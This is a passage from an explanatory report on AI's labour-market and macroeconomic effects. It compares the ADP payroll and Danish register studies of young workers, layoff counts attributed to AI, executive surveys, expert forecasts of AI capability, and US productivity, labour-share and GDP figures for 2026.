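The rest of the firm has to adjust as well. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote code more productively, but only part of that gain showed up in the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes were sent back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity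 — but does that translate to final outputs?* also describes much more code without a matching rise in new software.

Code review is a weak link inside a firm. A trial that times a programmer on a single task would measure all the time saved on that task but miss the delay as code waits for review. But a study of a staggered rollout, like Chen and Stratton's, covers only the period soon after firms adopt the tools. Firms may later hire more reviewers, write better automated tests or let AI do most of the checking, and each choice would lead to a different number of jobs.

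## Payroll records and government registers

In the customer support study, the newest agents gained the most from AI, which could mean that employers will need fewer of them. Payroll records can help test this because they count everyone a firm employs each month. But AI did not reach occupations at random, so researchers have to find a fair comparison. The two most detailed studies, one American and one Danish, use different comparisons.

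### The gap for young American workers

ADP runs the payroll for US firms that employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and splits them into five groups. Its August 2026 version reports six facts.

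They found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022), which is the paper's main figure. The gap is much smaller for people in their late twenties and disappears for older workers.

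The 19% gap can include young people who took jobs in less exposed occupations instead, so it is not the share who are out of work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become nurses. The totals are then 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is unemployed. Some of the 19% gap probably comes from such moves, but not all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9% while employment in every older age group grew.

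The gap is also consistent with the lack of economy-wide job losses, because few workers are that young. In November 2022, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7.4% of the sample used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If the shortfall in those groups equals 21% of the young workers they had, it amounts to 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

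The gap has grown steadily. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes from hiring, not layoffs. Since 2022, young workers in both more and less exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers have cut back more on hiring young people for exposed jobs.

The fifth fact is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people often hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this using the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates conversations where the user hands Claude a task from those where the two work on it together. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower. There was no similar fall in occupations where people mostly work with the AI, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. AI replacing some workers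 and complementing others would produce this pattern, and it is hard to see why interest rates or poor schooling would.

Pay has hardly reacted. Base salaries moved in much the same way in exposed and less exposed occupations. However, the records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software development.

To explain why young workers are affected first, Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly the first kind, which language models also learn from text. The evidence is only suggestive, because the link between textbook knowledge and slow hiring loses statistical significance once they account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

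### What happens within a single firm

Comparing occupations can mislead if the firms that employ many exposed workers have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a software company cuts every kind of job by 20% because its customers are spending less, while a hospital chain expands every kind by 10%. Across the two firms, exposed jobs do worse than less exposed ones because they make up a larger share of the software company's workforce, even though neither firm treated its exposed workers differently from its other workers.

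To remove such firm-level shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month. In the example, this comparison shows no gap. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, used this method for its headline figure, a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs.

That estimate has turned out to be fragile. The team has since improved how it matches job titles to occupations. With the new data and the loosest rules on which firms to include, the decline by June 2026 is about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next fifth. With the rules from 2025, it is about 5% in the most exposed fifth, which could be due to chance, and 12% in the next.

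They now lead with the 19% because it needs no statistical model. It is easier to understand, but it also includes whatever happened to particular firms, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect.

### Rival explanations for the gap

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back at about the same time. Pandemic schooling may also have left recent graduates less prepared, and remote work may have made employers less willing to hire people who need training. Even without AI, any of these could have reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations.

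Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar on the factor in question. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018.

| Comparing occupations with similar | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | −17.9 |
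| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Occupations sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The paper acknowledges that the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected offices.

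Over-hiring by technology companies does not explain much of the gap either. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points. It is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 points without technology firms.

Education is a more serious problem, because allowing for it halves the gap. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the gap falls further, from 19 points to 6, and the remainder could be due to chance. If something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs in general, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better.

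The paper has evidence for both interpretations. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so weaker graduates cannot fully explain the decline. But in occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. This counts against the AI explanation, because these occupations include much of the work that language models do best.

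Frank and co-authors argued in 2026 that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then declined. Compared with the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, returning the exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so a return to normal would not explain them.

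According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard notes, the gap becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls. The lab thinks the declines before then were probably not due to AI.

ADP's sample may also be unrepresentative, because its clients are larger than the average firm and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. It was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, and a gap that small could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the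 most exposed jobs. They disagree partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its answers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the gap. The evidence supports a real fall in junior hiring in office jobs exposed to AI, but AI could explain anything from very little to most of it.

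### Chatbot users in Denmark

Researchers in Denmark can link survey answers to official pay records. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers, for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark matched the responses to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

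They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed instead of where they ended up. Suppose people who now use chatbots earned $109 before ChatGPT for every $100 that similar non-users earned, and two years later the figures are $115 and $106. Both groups gained $6, so the estimated effect is zero. Comparing only the later figures would attribute to chatbots a $9 gap that existed before ChatGPT.

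As in the customer support study, the comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed equally without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the earnings of people who later used AI were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so their main estimates allow for that trend.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the whole difference existed before November 2022. The estimated effect of chatbots on earnings and hours is close to zero, and the margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% also said that AI had not affected their earnings.

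In the same study, about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Total hours and the rates at which jobs appeared and disappeared changed no differently at these workplaces than elsewhere.

Early-career employment in Denmark fell in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Given the margin of error, chatbots could have lowered that share by at most 0.33 points at a workplace that encouraged them. Even if every such workplace had seen a drop that large, chatbots would account for only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the total drop, or less than a quarter.

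Most chatbot users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. Some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written, and even teachers who never used chatbots had to look out for homework written by AI. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially into IT support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few people switched to noticeably change the average. Chatbots may have helped them move into better-paid work, or people new to an occupation may find chatbots more useful.

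### Why the two studies disagree

The two sets of results differ less than their headlines do. In both countries pay barely moved, total employment did not fall, and young people's employment weakened in exposed occupations. The studies disagree about whether AI is the reason, largely because they make different comparisons.

The American study compares occupations without separating firms that use AI from those that don't, because ADP removes the firms' names and the researchers cannot match them to adoption records. The Danish study compares users with non-users within the same occupation. Suppose every employer of junior programmers cuts hiring by 10% because they expect AI to do the work soon. The Danish method would show no effect, since hiring fell equally at employers with and without chatbots, while the American method would include the full 10%. If a weak economy caused the same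 cut, the Danish method would correctly exclude it, and the American method would wrongly count it as part of the gap linked to AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-users are likely to be small, because chatbots would mostly affect other workplaces by changing pay or hiring at those that adopt them, and they found no such changes. But this argument does not cover firms that stop hiring before they adopt anything, and Humlum and Vestergaard list such hiring freezes among the possible causes of the Danish decline. Their comparison group also included chatbot users. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one every day, compared with 18% daily use where employers encouraged chatbot use but did nothing more.

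The period probably matters a great deal, because the Danish records stop at the end of 2024. If the Stanford lab is right that AI played little part in the US gap before 2024, the two studies overlap for only about one year in which AI could have had an effect. AI tools in 2024 were also mostly chatbots that answered questions, whereas agents now complete two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

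Everyone in the Danish survey already worked in one of the 11 occupations, so the results on individual earnings leave out new graduates whom nobody hired. Only the comparison of workplaces could detect a fall in graduate hiring. Employers can stop hiring at once but rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a change in demand for workers would normally affect entry-level hiring long before pay. The lack of any effect on earnings is therefore weak evidence that demand has not changed.

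The choice of country explains less, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danes adopted chatbots about as quickly as Americans did.

The Danish study is strong evidence that, up to the end of 2024, chatbots had little effect on people who already had jobs. It also makes it unlikely that employers' actual use of chatbots caused most of the early drop in junior hiring. It cannot settle whether AI caused the American gap to grow from 15% to 19% after July 2025.

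### What other labour market monitors find

Broader statistics mostly agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. However, this comparison misses graduates who have never worked. US unemployment figures classify people by their last job, so a graduate looking for a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer.

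The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that exposure to AI had no visible link to changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that had started before AI was widespread, according to beSpacific's repost of the findings, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that, in a newer analysis by the lab, exposed workers were still not changing occupations more often or staying unemployed for longer.

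Research using government records gives the American payroll study some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, which found a similar pattern by age and industry and a fall in hiring for entry-level jobs. They also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The ADP data, by contrast, show no visible role for layoffs.

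Payroll records and the Danish register of employees both leave out the self-employed. If a freelance translator's clients switch to machine translation, she may lose her income without either source recording a job loss. Firms can drop freelancers faster than employees, so studies that use these sources may miss some of the earliest losses.

The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) reports that Peter Orszag, who runs the investment bank Lazard, bet at a March conference that AI would increasingly affect the labour market over the next five years, although it had not had much effect yet. Nothing in the employment records contradicts this view.

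### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times the October figure. In the year through November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The AI figures come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report.

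These numbers are small beside the whole labour market. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since Challenger began counting them separately in 2023. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so if all those cuts had happened and nobody affected had found another job, the unemployment rate would be about 0.13 percentage points higher. The rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

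Announced job cuts can also take years to carry out. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's multi-year plan probably accounts for much of the jump.

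Nobody checks the reasons companies give for job cuts, and blaming AI sounds more forward-looking than admitting to weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Some companies may therefore have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Cuts blamed on AI more than doubled this year, but total announced cuts fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from the government, which made very large cuts in 2025, but the total excluding government jobs still fell by roughly a quarter. If AI were causing many additional layoffs, the total would be more likely to rise.

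Some layoff announcements deserve more trust than others. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast advise naming the work AI changes in a layoff plan. Procter & Gamble at least names a part of its business and a date. The insurer Allstate is also planning to reduce staff through an AI efficiency programme. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count of job cuts, told reporters that companies citing AI in November included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record.

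The count can be too high, but it can also be too low because it includes only cuts to filled jobs. If AI is affecting employment mainly through hiring, as the ADP records suggest, most of the effect won't appear in layoff announcements. For example, a bookkeeping firm that doesn't replace a trainee who leaves has no layoff to announce.

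## Surveys of firms and forecasts by experts

A firm's owner can explain why it is hiring fewer people, which payroll records don't show, and what she plans to do next. She may not know how her staff use AI, though, and her plans may change.

### How many firms use AI

Two surveys from the winter of 2025–26 differ widely on the share of US firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports 18%, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 78%.

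Part of the gap comes from weighting. The 18% counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and a hospital with 105, and only the hospital uses AI. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 70% of its workers have an employer that does. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure to 32%, and the 78% is already weighted this way.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, including text generation, image creation, machine learning and robotics, and asked which ones the business currently used. A business that selected at least one counted as using AI.

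The Census figure for AI use has risen slowly. It stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts the Census data, shows that by early August about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the question then covered only AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

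Owners may also be unaware of much of their staff's AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. The gap between staff use and official adoption is wider in government. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers and found that, in the EU, 65% used AI but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted it. Danish workers, too, often used chatbots without their employer's encouragement.

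### What executives report and expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives or chief financial officers who already answered regular business surveys run by central banks or, in Australia, by a university. The survey asked how AI had affected the number of employees and the volume of sales per employee over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. For each question, executives chose one of five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%.

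| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Firms seeing no effect on employment | over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | about 0 | −0.7% |
| Firms seeing no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.3% | +1.4% |

US executives expected larger changes than average, with productivity up 2.3% and employment down 1.2%. Across the four countries, a 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Among British executives who expected cuts and said how they would make them, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people. This fits the American payroll records, where the gap for young workers came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

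The averages would understate a very large change, because Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. About 8% of firms expected AI to cut their employment by more than 5%. If those firms had cuts of 20% in mind, the average fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. The survey also leaves out any hiring by firms that do not exist yet and the extra spending that higher incomes would bring.

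Some evidence suggests that executives can forecast their own business. In the regular surveys, they also predict their sales and staff numbers a year ahead. In one comparison covering more than 35,000 forecasts, firms that expected sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than others grew about 5 points faster on average. But this comparison tests forecasts of ordinary business, not of AI's effects. Employees, who may know less about their firm's plans or may be more hopeful, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

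Company accounts show no clear gain either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large listed US companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that those with deeper AI adoption do not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Less productive firms may be more eager to adopt AI, which would hide a gain. Falling prices can also hide a gain, as they did when the town's bookkeepers halved their price and each brought in the same revenue as before.

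### Why hours saved need not become output

Workers report much larger effects than executives do, most clearly in science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

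For example, a scientist who works 40 hours a week might spend three hours at her desk and seven in the laboratory on each hypothesis, so she tests four a week. AI cuts the desk work to one hour per hypothesis, which saves her eight hours a week. If she can spend those hours in the laboratory, she tests five hypotheses a week, a gain of 25%. If other people have booked the equipment for those hours, she may use the time to think of eight more hypotheses that she can't test, and she still tests four a week despite saving the same eight hours.

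Checking AI output also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that timing a task can't settle how much time a tool saves, because some of the work may have moved to a later date or to whoever finds the mistakes. A fair comparison would follow the work, with and without the tool, until somebody uses the result.

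Self-reports can be wrong even about how long work takes. The developers in METR's study felt faster with AI but were slower. The scientists also came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and most of the researchers who surveyed them work for Google, which sells AI. OpenAI's own survey, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), has a similar problem. It found that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but it covered scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

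The time a few heavy users save is also a poor guide to what the typical worker saves. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 American workers last summer through an online panel that was not a random sample. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved. Employers seem to notice when use is widespread. Where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers said their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

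### Forecasts that AI will outdo the experts

The executives' three years run to about the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI could overtake people at most office work before then. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. It says such systems could automate all white-collar work. The forecast assumes nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

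Lifland and colleagues base their reasoning on AI speeding up its own development. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their largest piece of evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

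METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.2 times. The forecasts also change quickly. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even the group's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now believes it is.

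Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when AI would outperform people at all tasks, and the median answer was 2047 (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). That survey is now old, and much of the progress that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast came after it.

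### Capability or economics?

Karger and colleagues, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, wanted to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours.

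One survey described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

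People then forecast the economy twice, once giving their overall view and once assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median forecasts for about 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% when the survey ended.

| Group | Yearly GDP growth, overall view | Yearly GDP growth, rapid AI | Participation, overall view | Participation, rapid AI |
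|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall from today's level, about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to things like an ageing population. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists forecast 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario, well below the 10–20% that Amodei has warned of.

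Economists expected modest effects mainly because they anticipated a delay like those with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and work that still needs people, much as in the weak-link models.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement came less from different beliefs about AI's capabilities than from different beliefs about its economic effects. When economists assumed rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for 2050 rose from 2.5% to 3.5%. But within that scenario, the median economist's 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, so knowing how capable AI will be would remove only a small part of the uncertainty about growth.

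This result describes the people surveyed, who also disagree widely with the AI Futures Project about how capable AI will become. The economists gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI at least as advanced in office work two or more years earlier.

Pooled together, the economists' answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be below 45% if AI progress is rapid. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the chance of both happening is roughly 2%. If the economists accepted a 50% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, it would be roughly 7%. On these figures, most economists would not expect mass replacement even if they adopted the forecasters' view of the technology. They might expect more of it if the survey had described AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which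 goes beyond its rapid scenario.

The economists who answered may not be typical either. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region but could not adjust for interest in AI.

### Who has been right so far

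People who expected fast progress in AI capabilities have recently been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

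The slow scenario already looks too slow. In that scenario, AI does half of one-day freelance software jobs in 2030. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had completed 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a professional more than a day. The comparison is loose because the scenario also requires AI to be as reliable as a person, but the 39% probability that economists gave to slow progress now seems too high.

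A forecaster who is right about AI capability may still be wrong about jobs. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions mostly came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Executives' forecasts of their own staff numbers have been fairly accurate, but only one year ahead and in years when AI was replacing few people.

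## National statistics on productivity and growth

Executives at US firms told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. A gain of that size across the whole economy would matter a great deal, but it would be hard to spot in official statistics, which move by more than that from quarter to quarter for other reasons.

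### The latest productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official US productivity figures, which cover businesses outside farming. According to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The BLS first estimated 3.6% and raised the figure mainly because newer GDP data showed more output.

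An annual rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. Productivity actually rose by about 1.2% during the quarter. It grew by 2.4% over the whole year, so about half of the year's growth came in this one quarter. In the three quarters before it, productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6%.

| Period | Labour productivity growth, per year |
|---|---|
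| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has grown faster in the current business cycle than in the previous one, which began with a financial crisis, but its growth is close to the average since 1947. If productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. AI could have produced only part of that difference, because the cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

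Economists have other explanations for the strong quarter. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics mentions heavy investment in equipment and research. He adds that many workers found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to become good at them. Inventories may also have helped. When the first GDP estimate came out in October, James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that the big difference from the previous quarter was a build-up of goods that firms had made but not sold. Those goods count as output, but firms can't keep adding to their stocks for ever.

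Hours worked are more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing people. They did not change during the quarter and grew by 0.2% over the year, while output grew by 2.6%. Productivity therefore rose because businesses produced more, not because they used less labour, although hours might have grown faster without AI.

### The labour share

Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share under AGI, so it is tempting to read the record as an early sign. The share has a simple formula, though, which leaves room for many other causes:

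labour share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of a unit of output

The part in brackets is the labour cost of one unit of output. Over the year hourly pay rose by 4.2% and productivity by 2.4%, so this cost rose by 1.8%. If businesses raise their prices by more than that, the labour share falls. For example, a 3% price rise would reduce it from 53.3% to 52.7%, whether or not businesses used AI.

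Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the fall in workers' share of US income largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to older kinds of automation, capital spending and firms hiring less after taking on too many people (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Hourly compensation still rose by 0.7% over the year after inflation, less than a third of the rise in productivity.

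The AI boom could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and pays workers $53, and then a chip designer with few employees adds $2 of output and pays $0.40 in wages. The labour share drops from 53% to 52.4%, although nobody has lost a job or any pay. To attribute a fall in the labour share to AI replacing workers, economists would need to see the share fall most in the industries and firms that use AI most.

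### Building AI and using it

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Much of the commentary credited AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, noted that, by the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%. These figures reflect the building of AI. GDP can grow a lot from that investment even if the use of AI has not yet produced more goods and services from the same hours of work.

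A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its growth rate, so one that makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 37.4% adds about 0.37 percentage points. However, GDP counts only what a country produces. When a US company buys a $1 million server assembled abroad, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged. American builders' work on the data centre that houses the server does add to GDP. Roytburg cites calculations by the economist Joseph Politano that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion this summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

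The economist Menzie Chinn has split each quarter's growth into three parts: investment in computers and software, imports of computers and chips, and everything else. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), he found that both the investment and the imports in the third quarter were larger than first reported. They were about equal, so they roughly cancelled out, and by this accounting nearly all of the quarter's growth came from the rest of the economy.

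Chinn's categories include ordinary office computers but leave out data centre buildings, though he says including them would not have changed the overall picture through 2025. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) also count data centres and power facilities, and they scale down the import figures because some imported computers go to consumers. They estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but that the net effect varied a lot and shrank when imports surged.

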